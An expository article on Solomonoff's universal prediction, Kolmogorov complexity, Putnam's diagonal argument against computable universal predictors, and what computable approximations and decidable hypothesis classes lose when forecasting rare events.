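# Computable approximations to universal prediction and the forecasting of rare events

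## What universal prediction is

Universal prediction is the search for a single forecasting method that works on data with any kind of pattern. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff published the best-known proposal in 1964. His method uses every hypothesis that a computer program can express, gives shorter programs more weight at first, and adjusts the weights as data arrive. In theory, its forecasts approach the correct probabilities for any source of data that a computer could simulate. No computer can complete the calculation, so people who use the method have to include fewer hypotheses or stop the calculation early. These shortcuts reduce accuracy most for events with few or no precedents, because the data do little to correct poor starting assumptions.

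Philosophers have long asked whether past cases justify any forecast. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* quotes the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who objected that a rule drawn from some cases may fail on the others, and that nobody can review every case. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that many modern philosophers of probability accept a version of this objection. They hold that every forecaster starts from assumptions that suit some circumstances and fail in others, so no starting point is universal. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) nevertheless argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that Solomonoff's method solves the problem of formalising inductive inference. Sterkenburg works through the same mathematics and concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. Much of the disagreement is about whether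 a forecaster that nobody can run still counts as a method.

### Forecasting one day at a time

A forecaster keeps a daily record, entering 1 if a dangerous event, such as a river breaking its banks, happens that day and 0 if it does not. Each evening the forecaster uses the string of entries so far, x, to give a probability that tomorrow's entry will be 1. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, held that almost all problems of induction fit this setting, and Rathmanner and Hutter argue that classification and curve-fitting problems do too.

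A *hypothesis* is a rule that gives a probability for the next observation after any past observations. Multiplying its successive forecasts together yields the probability μ(x) that it gives to a whole record x. The empty record has probability 1, and the probabilities of the two possible continuations add up to the probability of the record they continue:

μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x)

Mathematicians call such a function a probability measure. It determines the forecasts, since the probability of a 1 after x is μ(x1)/μ(x). The measure is *computable* if some program can calculate μ(x) for any x to any desired precision. A fair coin gives a simple computable measure, μ(x) = 2⁻ᵗ for every record x of t days. A strict timetable, such as "every seventh day and never otherwise", also gives a computable measure, which puts all its probability on a single endless sequence.

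*Log loss* scores a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A forecast of one half has a loss of one bit whether or not the event happens. A forecast of 1 in 1,000 has a loss of 0.0014 bits if the event doesn't happen and about 10 bits if it does. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the total loss over a record x is −log μ(x). A predictor's *regret* is its loss minus that of another chosen predictor on the same data.

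### Mixtures of hypotheses

A forecaster with several hypotheses on the list need not choose between them. A *mixture predictor* averages their forecasts. Each hypothesis i starts with a prior weight w(i) above zero, and the weights sum to at most 1. After each day the forecaster multiplies every weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that day's outcome, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. The mixture's probability for a whole record, ξ(x), is the sum of all the w(i)μᵢ(x). From this a strong result follows in two lines:

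ξ(x) = Σⱼ w(j)μⱼ(x) ≥ w(i)μᵢ(x)

regret against i = log [μᵢ(x)/ξ(x)] ≤ log [1/w(i)] = −log w(i)

The first line holds because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. The bound applies to every record of any length and requires no assumptions about where the data come from. A hypothesis with a prior weight of 1 in 1,000 can outperform the mixture by at most 10 bits, however long the record is. But the bound compares the mixture only with the hypotheses on the list, so if all of them forecast badly, the mixture may too.

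An example with three hypotheses shows how the weights change. *Rare* gives the event a 1% chance every day, *Frequent* gives it 20% every day, and *Cycle* gives it 90% on every fourth day and 10% on the others. Their prior weights are 50%, 25% and 25%, respectively. The event happens on days 4 and 8.

| Record so far | Rare | Frequent | Cycle | Mixture's forecast for the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
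| none | 50% | 25% | 25% | 8% |
| 000 | 61% | 16% | 23% | 24% |
| 0001 | 2.5% | 13% | 84% | 11% |
| 0001000 | 3.4% | 9.5% | 87% | 80% |
| 00010001 | 0.04% | 2.4% | 97.6% | 10% |

Three quiet days raise Rare's weight from 50% to 61%. The event on day 4 then multiplies Rare's weight by 0.01 and Cycle's by 0.9, which leaves Rare with 2.5% after rescaling. Over the eight days the mixture loses 3.18 bits and Cycle loses 1.22, so the regret is 1.96 bits, within the bound of −log ¼ = 2. But the mixture can predict the four-day pattern only because Cycle is one of its hypotheses. Without Cycle, the forecast for day 8 would be 15% instead of 80%, and no amount of further data would enable a mixture of the other two hypotheses to predict the pattern.

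The obvious remedy is to put every hypothesis on the list. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have equal weight, and some rule has to divide the weight among them.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Solomonoff's rule is based on the length of programs. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x on a fixed universal computer, one that can simulate any other computer given its description. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because the shortest program has to contain almost the whole list.

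Regular strings are rare. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each produces at most one string, so fewer than 1 in 1,000 strings of length n have a complexity below n − 10. Zvonkin and Levin's survey of the early theory, *The Complexity of Finite Objects and the Development of the Concepts*, gives a general form of this count and proves that no program can compute K.

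Suppose a program could compute K. A second program could then use it to go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one with complexity above m. This second program needs a fixed number of bits for its instructions, plus a few more to state m (about 20 when m is a million), so for large enough m it is far shorter than m bits. But no program of m bits or fewer can print a string with complexity above m. This contradiction shows that no program can compute K.

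One can still approximate K(x) from above. Zvonkin and Levin do this by running all programs up to slightly more than the length of x for t steps each, and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. As t grows, this length falls until it reaches K(x). They add that one cannot tell at any step whether it has already done so, since some shorter program may still be running.

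### The universal prior

The *universal prior*, M, assigns to each string of bits x the probability that a universal computer's output begins with x when each input bit is set by a fair coin toss. The computer reads its input from left to right and never erases its output. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008), Solomonoff writes M(x) as a sum over the inputs that make the output begin with x, each contributing 2^(−n), where n is its length in bits. To avoid double counting, he includes an input only if dropping its last bit would leave an output that does not yet begin with x. A 10-bit input contributes about a thousandth and a 20-bit input about a millionth, so x has a high probability if a short program can print it.

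*A Technical Introduction* explains why this procedure amounts to a mixture of hypotheses. Before the universal computer can print anything, the coin tosses must happen to spell out the description of some machine. Later tosses serve as that machine's input. Each machine fed with random bits acts as a hypothesis about the data, weighted by the chance that coin tosses spell out the machine's description. The regret bound therefore applies to M as well. Against a hypothesis whose shortest description is 100 bits long, M's regret is at most 100 bits, give or take a constant.

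Some inputs make the computer print part of a record and then calculate for ever without printing anything more. For example, a small machine might print zeros without end if its input starts with 0, print a 1 and then copy out the remaining input if it starts with 10, and print a 1 and then nothing more if it starts with 11. Its output begins with 1 in half of all cases, with 10 in an eighth, and with 11 in another eighth. The missing quarter is the cases where it prints nothing after the 1. A function of this kind, in which the probabilities of a record's continuations can sum to less than the probability of the record itself, is a *semimeasure*, and its forecasts of 0 and 1 can sum to less than one.

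Solomonoff rescales the two forecasts so that they add up to one, which in the example makes each of them one half after a first 1. According to a 2008 abstract of his in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, the probability missing before rescaling, summed over all steps, has an expected total of at most k ln 2, where k is the Kolmogorov complexity of the source of the data. For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, that limit is about 69. Because it applies only to the total, it does not show at which steps a lot of probability is missing.

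Solomonoff's 1964 paper set out four models of induction, one of which assigned prior probabilities according to the length of inputs to a universal computer, but according to its abstract "few rigorous results are presented". Andrei Kolmogorov arrived at the notion of complexity independently in 1963 and 1964, as he acknowledged in a statement reproduced in the memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*. His student Leonid Levin laid most of the rigorous foundation. *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (Levin 2010), a translation of Levin's 1971 dissertation, covers all distributions over finite strings that a program can approximate from below. One of them is the largest, up to a constant factor. The negative logarithm of the probability it gives a string x lies between K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and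 K(x) + 2 log K(x), up to an additive constant. For a string with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the two quantities therefore differ by at most about 20 bits, apart from that constant. So for finite strings, the probability that a random program outputs x nearly determines the length of the shortest program for x, and vice versa.

### What convergence promises

The main attraction of M is that if the data come from a computable measure μ, M's forecasts approach those of μ with probability one, even though the forecaster does not know μ. By the inequality behind the regret bound, M(x) is never less than a fixed fraction of μ(x), so any event with positive probability under μ also has positive probability under M. A theorem published by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962 shows that this property implies convergence. Solomonoff proved a more quantitative version, in which the expected sum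 of the squared differences between M's forecasts and μ's over an infinite sequence is finite and grows with the complexity of μ.

*Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) distinguishes *universal reliability*, which is good performance whatever process generates the data, from *universal optimality*, which is performance not much worse than that of any other possible method on any data. The convergence theorem concerns reliability and assumes that the source is computable. The statistician Mark Schervish has remarked that, as far as he knows, nature is not restricted to computable processes. The regret bound concerns optimality and makes no assumption about the source, but it compares M only with the predictors in the mixture.

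### Dependence on the universal computer

The definitions of K and M depend on the choice of a universal computer. Solomonoff and Kolmogorov each proved that this choice has a bounded effect. A universal computer U can run the programs of any other computer V once it has read an interpreter for V. If the interpreter takes c bits, complexity on U exceeds complexity on V by at most c, and M on U is at least 2⁻ᶜ times M on V. Over a long enough record, a fixed number of bits is negligible, so the complexity per day is nearly the same on any two universal computers.

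For a record of fixed length, the choice of universal computer can have an arbitrarily large effect on the forecast. From any universal computer U, we can build a second one that passes the rest of its input to U if the first bit is 1, and prints 1,000 zeros and then ones forever if the first bit is 0. The new computer is also universal, because it can do everything U can with one extra input bit. But half of all random inputs start with 0, so after 1,000 quiet days, a forecaster who uses this computer gives the dangerous event a probability of at least one half for the next day. If a first bit of 0 produces zeros forever instead, the same record yields a lower forecast than U would give. Both forecasters satisfy the convergence theorem.

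Solomonoff saw the freedom to choose the computer as an opportunity. A researcher who knows something about the subject can choose a computer on which the useful concepts have short descriptions, and will then need less data. Sterkenburg reports that many consider the dependence on this choice a main challenge to the theory, and he points out that an argument for a particular computer looks very much like an argument for a particular set of assumptions. Both positions imply that someone has to supply judgement about the subject before the data arrive, and that judgement can determine the forecast when the record is short.

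The difficulty remains if one explains M's success by its preference for short programs, in keeping with Occam's razor, the maxim that one should not multiply assumptions without need. Sterkenburg objects that one can replace the fair coin tosses with any other computable measure that gives no single endless sequence positive probability, and still get exactly the same family of universal priors. The link between probability and program length then disappears, but the convergence theorem still holds, because its proof relies on every hypothesis in the mixture having positive weight.

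### Grades of computability

How far a program can get with a quantity is a matter of degree, and three grades recur in the theory.

A number is *computable* if a program can calculate it to any requested precision, with a guaranteed bound on the error. All the figures in the table above are computable.

A number is *semicomputable from below* if a program can produce an endless series of estimates that never fall and that approach the number, but without any guarantee on the error. M(x) is of this kind. One runs all inputs side by side and, each time one of them prints an output that begins with x, adds its contribution to the total. The total only goes up, and nobody can know how much is still to come. (K is the mirror image, since its estimates only come down.)

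A number is *limit-computable* if the estimates eventually approach it but may move up and down on the way, with no way to tell how close the current one is. M's forecasts are limit-computable. A forecast is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and the estimates of both parts rise as the calculation goes on. Suppose the estimates are 0.02 and 0.10, which makes the forecast 20%. Later the calculation finds a new program for x, the estimates become 0.02 and 0.16, and the forecast falls to 12.5%. Later still they are 0.08 and 0.22, and the forecast rises to about 36%. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that these forecasts are not semicomputable from below, and credits Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter with the first proof. Forecasts rescaled to sum to one are still only limit-computable.

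Restricting the mixture to computable measures does not avoid the problem, because no program can list exactly those measures. No computable predictor can find every computable pattern, by an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In practice, forecasts have deadlines, so someone has to stop the calculation and use the current estimate. Sterkenburg notes that if the stopping rule is a program, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and the universal guarantee no longer applies.

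### Rare events

A *rare event* is an event with few or no past occurrences in the forecaster's data. The same event can therefore be rare for one forecaster and common for another. For example, a flood that happens every spring is rare for a forecaster whose river gauge was installed after the most recent flood.

Mixture predictors improve through repetition. Their weights change only when hypotheses give different probabilities to what happened, and two hypotheses about a rare event give almost the same probability to a day without it. If one hypothesis puts the daily chance at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000, each day without the event shifts the odds between them by 0.0013 bits. Shifting the odds by a factor of ten takes 2,557 such days, or seven years. A single occurrence shifts them by the same factor in one day, but if the event is a disaster, the forecast was needed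 before it happened.

A change in the source is harder still. Solomonoff discusses a system that has answered many questions about algebra with small errors and then suddenly faces questions about linguistics. Its errors are likely to grow. The theorem still holds, because a source that covers both subjects has a longer description and therefore a higher bound on total error, which allows for large errors on the first linguistics questions.

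"No dangerous event ever happens" and "the first dangerous event happens on day 3,000" are both computable hypotheses, and the second needs only a few more bits to state the date. Both give the same probability to every observation through day 2,999, so the ratio of their weights is unchanged until then. That ratio comes from the prior, which depends on the choice of universal computer.

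## Why no computable predictor finds every computable pattern

The universal prior M covers every computable hypothesis, but no program can calculate its forecasts to a guaranteed precision. In 1963 Hilary Putnam published a proof that no computable predictor can cover every computable hypothesis. His proof shows how to take any computable predictor and construct a computable pattern that it never detects.

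### Putnam's argument

Putnam was criticising the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for how strongly any body of evidence supports any hypothesis. As Sterkenburg explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam held that a correct formula of this kind would amount to the design of a cleverest possible learning machine. His argument against such a machine has three premises:

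1. A universal method detects every computable pattern. If a program could generate the record, then after enough days the method gives the correct next entry a probability above one half, and it continues to do so.
2. A universal method is computable, so a program can work out its forecast after any record.
3. No method does both.

Putnam defended the demand for detection by pointing to scientific practice. He thought scientists would eventually notice any computable pattern, so a formula meant to reconstruct their reasoning should detect it too. One of his examples was a law that every prime-numbered position in a sequence is red. The demand for computability rests on the idea that a method must be possible to carry out.

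Only the third premise needs a proof. For any computable predictor p, we can write a program that builds a record one entry at a time. At each step, the program calculates the probability p gives to the next entry being 1. If that probability is below one half, the program enters a 1, and otherwise it enters a 0. The result is a *diagonal sequence*, in which p never gives the actual next entry a probability above one half. Because a program generates this sequence, its pattern is computable, but p fails to detect it.

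A program can calculate p's forecasts only to finite precision, so it may be unable to recognise an exact tie. But it can always choose an entry to which p gives a probability at most slightly above one half. This is enough for the argument, because a predictor that had detected a strict pattern would give the entries probabilities close to one.

### A diagonal sequence for Laplace's rule

*Laplace's rule* forecasts a 1 with probability (ones + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of days so far and "ones" is the number of 1s among them. The forecast starts at one half and follows the observed frequency more closely as n grows. Putnam's construction gives the following record.

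| Day | Record so far | Forecast of a 1 | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6 | 01010 | 3/7 | 1 |

The record alternates 010101 without end. The pattern is easy to see within a few days, but the rule counts only the 1s and ignores their order, so its forecasts stay at or just below one half. Over the first 100 days it loses 103 bits, compared with 100 for a forecaster who says 50% every day and 0 for the hypothesis "alternate, starting with 0".

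Suppose we add that hypothesis to the predictor, using a mixture that gives it a prior weight of 1 in 1,000 and gives Laplace's rule the rest. On the record 010101… the mixture does well, and after nine days the alternating hypothesis has more than half of the weight. But the mixture is also computable, so it has a diagonal sequence of its own. The mixture gives a 1 on day 1 a probability of 49.95%, so the construction enters a 1. That refutes the alternating hypothesis and leaves only Laplace's rule in the mixture. The full sequence is 10010101…, which is 10 followed by the same alternation.

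The threshold of one half can also be changed. Suppose the program enters 0s until the forecast of a 1 falls below 1 in 1,000, then enters a single 1, and repeats. Against Laplace's rule, this puts an event on day 1,000, day 2,000, day 3,000 and so on. The rule gives each event a probability just under 1 in 1,000 and loses about 10 bits every time. It estimates the long-run frequency correctly but never detects that the events come exactly 1,000 days apart. The same construction works against any computable predictor whose forecast always drops below 1 in 1,000 after enough days without an event. It produces a computable record in which the predictor gives every event a probability below 1 in 1,000.

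### Attempts to relax the requirements

Carnap replied that no physicist would take a law about prime-numbered positions seriously. He proposed to consider only laws of finite span, in which the probability of an entry depends on a fixed number of entries just before it. This avoids the contradiction. A program can list all the strict laws of finite span, and a computable mixture can detect every one of them. The diagonal sequence of that mixture then follows some law of longer reach, which Carnap was willing to miss. (The alternating record is no such case, since each of its entries depends only on the one before. Laplace's rule fails even by Carnap's standard.)

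Putnam believed that only formulas of Carnap's type had the defect. He recommended the *hypothetico-deductive method*, which predicts with the earliest hypothesis proposed by scientists that agrees with all the data so far. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, the method will eventually adopt it and keep using it.

Sterkenburg, following an earlier analysis by Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour, objects that the success of Putnam's method depends on the hypotheses it is given. No program can list every computable pattern without also listing rules that at some point stop giving predictions, because a list without such rules would turn Putnam's method into a computable predictor that detects every computable pattern, which his proof rules out. So either the supply of hypotheses leaves some patterns out, or it comes from a source that no program can imitate. Human inventiveness might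 be such a source, but it is hard to see how anyone could find out. A mixture predictor given the same hypotheses would also converge on the true one, so Putnam's proof applies equally to all methods.

Putnam also demanded that an inductive logic assign probabilities to hypotheses stated in a language rich enough for all of science, which has to include arithmetic. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) study the consequences of this demand in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, starting from a framework that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982. In that framework, every truth of arithmetic has probability 1 and every falsehood has probability 0. Defining such a probability function in the language of arithmetic would also define arithmetical truth in that language, which the logician Alfred Tarski proved impossible. These probabilities are therefore much further from being computable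 than M's forecasts, which can be defined in arithmetic.

Gaifman and Snir responded by requiring a definition only for simple empirical sentences. Mercier and colleagues object that this leaves out the arithmetic that made the language rich. They replace truth with provability in the framework and obtain probabilities that can be defined in arithmetic but still cannot be computed by any program.

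### The escape through semicomputable semimeasures

Solomonoff and Levin avoided the diagonal argument by enlarging the class of hypotheses, an idea from the theory of computable functions. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … that return a whole number for every input. Then the function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and return a whole number for every input, but it would differ from every fₙ at input n. So no program can list them all. A program can, however, list all programs, including those that run forever on some inputs. The diagonal construction then causes no contradiction, because if the nth program never returns a value on input n, neither does g, so g can be on the list.

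Semimeasures that are semicomputable from below correspond to programs that may never answer. A program can list all of these semimeasures, and a suitably weighted mixture of them is also in the class. M is such a mixture, so for each semimeasure in the class, M gives every record at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the semimeasure gives it. No computable measure can cover all the computable measures in this way.

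*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a diagonal sequence to show that M is not computable. If M were computable, a program could build a sequence by choosing, each day, an entry to which M gives a probability of one half or less. After t days, M's probability for the sequence so far would be at most 2⁻ᵗ. But the sequence would be computable, and M gives every computable sequence a fixed positive weight, say 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. M's probability could then never fall below 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, which contradicts the first bound from day 501 on.

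M is semicomputable from below and covers everything else of that kind, but this is not enough for the escape to work, because a forecaster needs M's forecasts, and these are only limit-computable. Sterkenburg's short proof that they are not semicomputable from below goes as follows.

Suppose that M's forecasts were semicomputable from below, so that a program could produce estimates that approach each forecast without exceeding it. The program goes through the records 1, 11, 111 and so on, and keeps improving its estimates of the forecast of another 1 after each of them. An endless run of 1s is a computable pattern, so M's forecast must approach certainty, and some estimate eventually passes one half. The true forecast after that record is then also above one half, and the program adds a 0 to the record. It repeats the search with further runs of 1s, adding another 0 each time it finds a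 forecast above one half. The resulting sequence is computable, yet M repeatedly gives a probability above one half to an entry that does not occur. This contradicts the theorem that M's forecasts converge on every computable sequence.

The search requires only that one can calculate how many more confirming entries would bring the forecast above one half, which was Putnam's original version of the computability requirement. The search fails when forecasts are merely limit-computable, because an estimate above one half may later be revised down.

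Leike and Hutter prove that M's forecasts are not semicomputable from above either. They also consider removing all programs that stop printing, a more thorough fix for the missing probability than Solomonoff's rescaling. They show that the resulting mixture is not even limit-computable for some universal computers.

According to Sterkenburg, accepting all limit-computable predictors as methods would not give us a best one either, because the diagonal construction also works at this level and every higher level of the hierarchy of computability. He also asks why anyone who has given up on computability should still prefer M. A plain mixture of all computable measures converges on the same computable sources. It is also uncomputable, but its probabilities add up to one, and its underlying assumption (that a computable process generates the data) is easier to state.

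### How complex a general predictor has to be

A more modest aim is to detect all patterns up to some limit of complexity. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2018; first appeared in 2006) determines what this requires. Legg's predictors output 0 or 1 instead of a probability, and they may use unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it.

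Some very simple predictors learn very complex sequences. A program that always outputs 0 learns any sequence that is eventually all 0s, even one that begins with a million patternless entries. But every predictor has a diagonal sequence on which it is wrong every day. A program can generate that sequence by running the predictor and reversing its output, so the sequence is at most a constant number of bits more complex than the predictor.

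This gives a lower limit on the predictor's complexity. Suppose a predictor p learns every sequence with Kolmogorov complexity up to n. It fails on its own diagonal sequence, so that sequence must have complexity above n. But the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) plus a constant, so K(p) is at least n minus a constant. For example, a predictor that learns every sequence generated by a program of up to 1,000 bits must itself be about 1,000 bits long.

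Predictors close to this limit exist. One such predictor has a number h built in, which is the number of programs of n bits or fewer that print endless sequences. To forecast the next entry, it runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have printed enough symbols to reach that entry, and then copies one that agrees with the record so far. Once the record is long enough, the forecasts are always right for any sequence in the class. For n = 1,000, Legg's encoding of h takes about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the predictor adds a constant. However, no program can calculate h from n. If one could, the predictor would need only a few dozen bits to state n in place of h, and the lower limit rules out such a short predictor for large n.

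Legg also shows that, for large n, some of these sequences defeat every predictor much simpler than themselves, but they take extraordinarily long to generate. A single short predictor learns every sequence for which some program can produce the nth entry in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, at least from some point on. This predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, then predicts the next entry using one that matches the record so far. On day 100 that could take about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps, so the predictor is unusable in practice.

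A predictor that people can run may miss patterns that are fast enough to occur in practice. Legg points out that the same lower limit holds for measures of complexity that count computing time or memory, because reversing an output takes almost no extra time or memory. A fast predictor's diagonal sequence is therefore almost as fast to generate. For Laplace's rule, that sequence is 010101….

How much a gap matters depends on what produces the data. A river's level does not depend on anyone's forecast, so there is no general reason to expect it to follow the diagonal sequence of the forecaster's model. But an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate that sequence and act on it. A simple predictor's diagonal sequence may also be an ordinary timetable that arises without an opponent.

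Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In his last theorem, Legg finds such statements among those of the form "predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n". If the system could prove one of these for a large n, a short program could search all possible proofs in order until it found one, then print the predictor p it concerns. The program needs a fixed number of bits for its instructions and a few more to state n, so p would have a complexity far below n, which contradicts the lower limit on p's complexity. Beyond a certain n, the system can therefore prove no statement of this form, although infinitely many of them are true. For reasonable choices of the formal system and the universal computer, Legg puts this threshold on the order of 1,000 bits.

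He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly an experimental matter. The theorem itself rules out only proofs that a predictor learns *every* sequence up to a high complexity. It does not affect the regret bound for a mixture, which compares the predictor only with the hypotheses in the mixture.

### The dispute over approximation

Advocates of M accept that nobody can run it but argue that it can be approximated. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability could serve as a kind of "gold standard" for systems that learn from data. Approximations usually limit the number of computing steps or the length of the programs, and the estimates approach M as these limits grow. Leike and Hutter take a similar view and require any ideal model to be at least limit-computable, so that a user can stop the program at any time and take its current answer.

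Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that this defence undermines the standard reply to critics who object that M depends on the choice of universal computer. The reply is that the choice stops mattering in the long run, because the forecasts of any two universal priors converge with probability one, by the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins. Neth objects that the forecasts of computable approximations need not converge.

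For every computable predictor, Putnam's construction produces a diagonal sequence in which the predictor gives each entry a probability of at most one half. The predictor therefore gives the whole endless sequence probability zero, but another computable predictor can give it a positive probability. In Neth's example, one predictor treats every entry as a fair coin toss, so its diagonal sequence is all 0s if ties are broken towards 0. The other predictor gives probability one to the sequence of all 0s. Suppose 0 stands for a quiet day and 1 for a dangerous event. After 1,000 quiet days, the coin-toss predictor still gives a dangerous event the next day a probability of one half, while the other gives it zero, and more quiet days won't change either probability.

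Neth also cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one predictor gives a positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give a positive probability to *polarisation*, in which the same data drive the two towards complete disagreement. Admitting only approximations that rule out the same things would prevent this. But then all of them would rule out some of the same computable patterns in advance, and M was supposed to be free of such assumptions.

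Neth doubts that a physical agent, human or artificial, can have a prior that no program could compute. He grants that if one could, a defender could solve the problem by treating M's probabilities as the forecaster's real opinions and the approximations only as tools for estimating them.

Neth's argument shows that computable approximations lose the guarantee of agreement, but it does not show that two approximations in actual use will disagree. If they mix the same hypotheses and differ only in the positive weights, each still gives positive probability to everything the other does, so they converge as before. Lasting disagreement becomes possible when one includes hypotheses that the other leaves out. Even the original guarantee holds only with probability one, and there are sequences on which the priors of two universal computers never come to agree. It also does not cover short records,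 so it was never much use for forecasting rare events.

In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg objects to the word "approximation" itself. He argues that any computable method approximates M, given a suitable universal computer and suitable limits. For example, we can build a universal computer that starts running Laplace's rule immediately if the first input bit is 0, but waits a billion steps before running any other program if the first bit is 1. It is still universal, because the delay doesn't change what it can eventually compute. But a calculation that stops before a billion steps will find only Laplace's rule, which would then count as an approximation to universal prediction even though it never detects the pattern 010101…

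We therefore learn nothing about a method from the claim that it approximates M for some universal computer. The claim is informative if its author names the computer and the limits beforehand, because another method may then fail the test. Sterkenburg replies that the author would have to defend that choice of computer against all the others. The convergence theorem can't support the choice, because it holds equally for every universal computer.

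Sterkenburg also finds little practical advice in the ideal. Every approximation that can be run loses M's guarantee, and the theory gives no way to tell which approximations are better over the periods that matter to a user. In his view, the only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible. Advocates would add that simpler hypotheses should get more weight, but any computable predictor favours what is simple by some computable measure of description length, so the designer still has to choose a measure. He recommends that designers think hard about the assumptions their predictor has to make and which kinds of data those assumptions suit.

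## What is lost when the hypotheses are limited to a decidable class

To run a mixture on a computer, a forecaster has to choose hypotheses that the computer can handle. A *decidable class* is a set of hypotheses that a program can list in full, and whose every forecast it can compute in finite time to any precision. Every decidable class omits some computable hypotheses. The omissions are exotic in some classes but include easily written timetables in others.

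### Why every list is incomplete

A mixture over a decidable class is computable even if the class is infinite. Suppose the prior weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and we want the mixture's probability for a record to within one in a million. All hypotheses after the 21st have a combined weight of less than half a millionth. The program can therefore ignore them and calculate the first 21 probabilities to within half a millionth each. The next day's forecast is the ratio of two such probabilities. (The class should include the fair coin, which gives every record a positive probability, so that the program never has to divide by zero.)

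The regret bound still holds, so the mixture predicts almost as well as the best hypothesis in the class. But because the mixture is computable, there is a computable diagonal sequence on which it loses about one bit or more every day. The hypothesis that predicts this sequence with certainty cannot be in the class, because otherwise the regret bound would limit the mixture's total loss.

So no program can list all the computable measures together with instructions for calculating them. Such a list would form a decidable class, and the diagonal sequence of its mixture would give a computable measure that was not on the list.

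*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) gives a version of the diagonal argument for a single unknown number, which we can read as the date of the first dangerous event. Given any computable distribution P over the possible dates, we divide the days into blocks that double in length (day 1, days 2–3, days 4–7 and so on). In each block, we pick the day with the lowest probability under P. The nth block has 2ⁿ⁻¹ days, so that day's probability is at most 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. A second distribution, Q, gives the chosen day in block n a probability of 1/(n(n + 1)). These fractions sum to 1, and Q is computable because P is.

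The 20th block starts on day 524,288. Q gives its chosen day in that block a probability of 1 in 420, and P gives the same day at most 1 in 524,288, a difference of more than 1,200 times. This factor grows without limit in later blocks. For any computable prior over the date of a first event, another computable prior gives some dates a vastly higher probability.

### Four decidable classes

In a Markov source of order 10, the probability of an event depends only on the last ten days. The source has one probability for each of the 1,024 possible ten-day windows. A program can list all such sources if the probabilities are fractions. This class includes a source that produces an event every 11 days, because the event always follows ten quiet days. It excludes a source that produces an event every 12 days, because ten quiet days then precede both the event and the quiet day before it.

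**Finite-state sources** have a finite number of internal states. The current state determines the probability of an event, and each new entry moves the source to its next state. Every Markov source is a finite-state source whose state is its window, but a state can also store other information. A source with 12 states can count to 12, and one with two states can track whether the number of events so far is odd or even, however long ago they happened.

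Smith (2016), in *Prediction of Infinite Words with Automata*, shows that limiting a machine's number of states limits which sequences it can learn to predict. His machines guess a single symbol at each step, and they *master* a sequence if all their guesses are right from some point on. No machine with p states can master a sequence that repeats p + 1 quiet days followed by an event, because it must enter some state twice during the quiet days. If it has been guessing correctly, it will then keep cycling through the same states and guessing "quiet" until the event occurs, so its guess for the day of the event will be wrong.

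A mixture over finite-state sources of every size learns all periodic sequences, but it needs a memory that grows with the record. Smith describes a small machine that does this with less memory by reading the record at two places. It predicts that the next entry will equal the one at the trailing place, and widens the gap by one day after each wrong prediction. With an event every 12 days, the gap reaches 12 after at most 11 errors, and the predictions are right from then on.

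We can also allow all programs that produce their forecast for day n within, say, n² steps. To list them, we take every program, stop it at the step limit, and use a forecast of one half if it hasn't finished. This class covers counting, calendar rules and simple arithmetic on the day number. The mixture's diagonal sequence is not in the class because it takes too long to compute.

The hypotheses can be limited to programs that a formal theory, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, proves will deliver a forecast after every possible record. Going through the theory's proofs in order finds all of these programs, including extremely slow ones. If everything the theory proves about halting is true, the mixture over this class is computable. If the theory proves something false, the calculation may get stuck on a program that never answers. The program that generates the mixture's diagonal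 sequence always answers, but the theory cannot prove it. A proof would put that program in the class, and the mixture would then learn the sequence, which is constructed so that the mixture cannot learn it. A stronger theory may supply the proof, but the mixture over its class has another diagonal sequence.

| Class | Event every 12 days | Events on days 1, 2, 4, 8, … | Diagonal sequence of its mixture |
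|---|---|---|---|
| Markov, order 10 | left out | left out | left out |
| Finite-state, any size | included | left out | left out |
| Up to n² steps on day n | included | included | left out (too slow) |
| Proved to halt in arithmetic | included | included | left out (no proof) |

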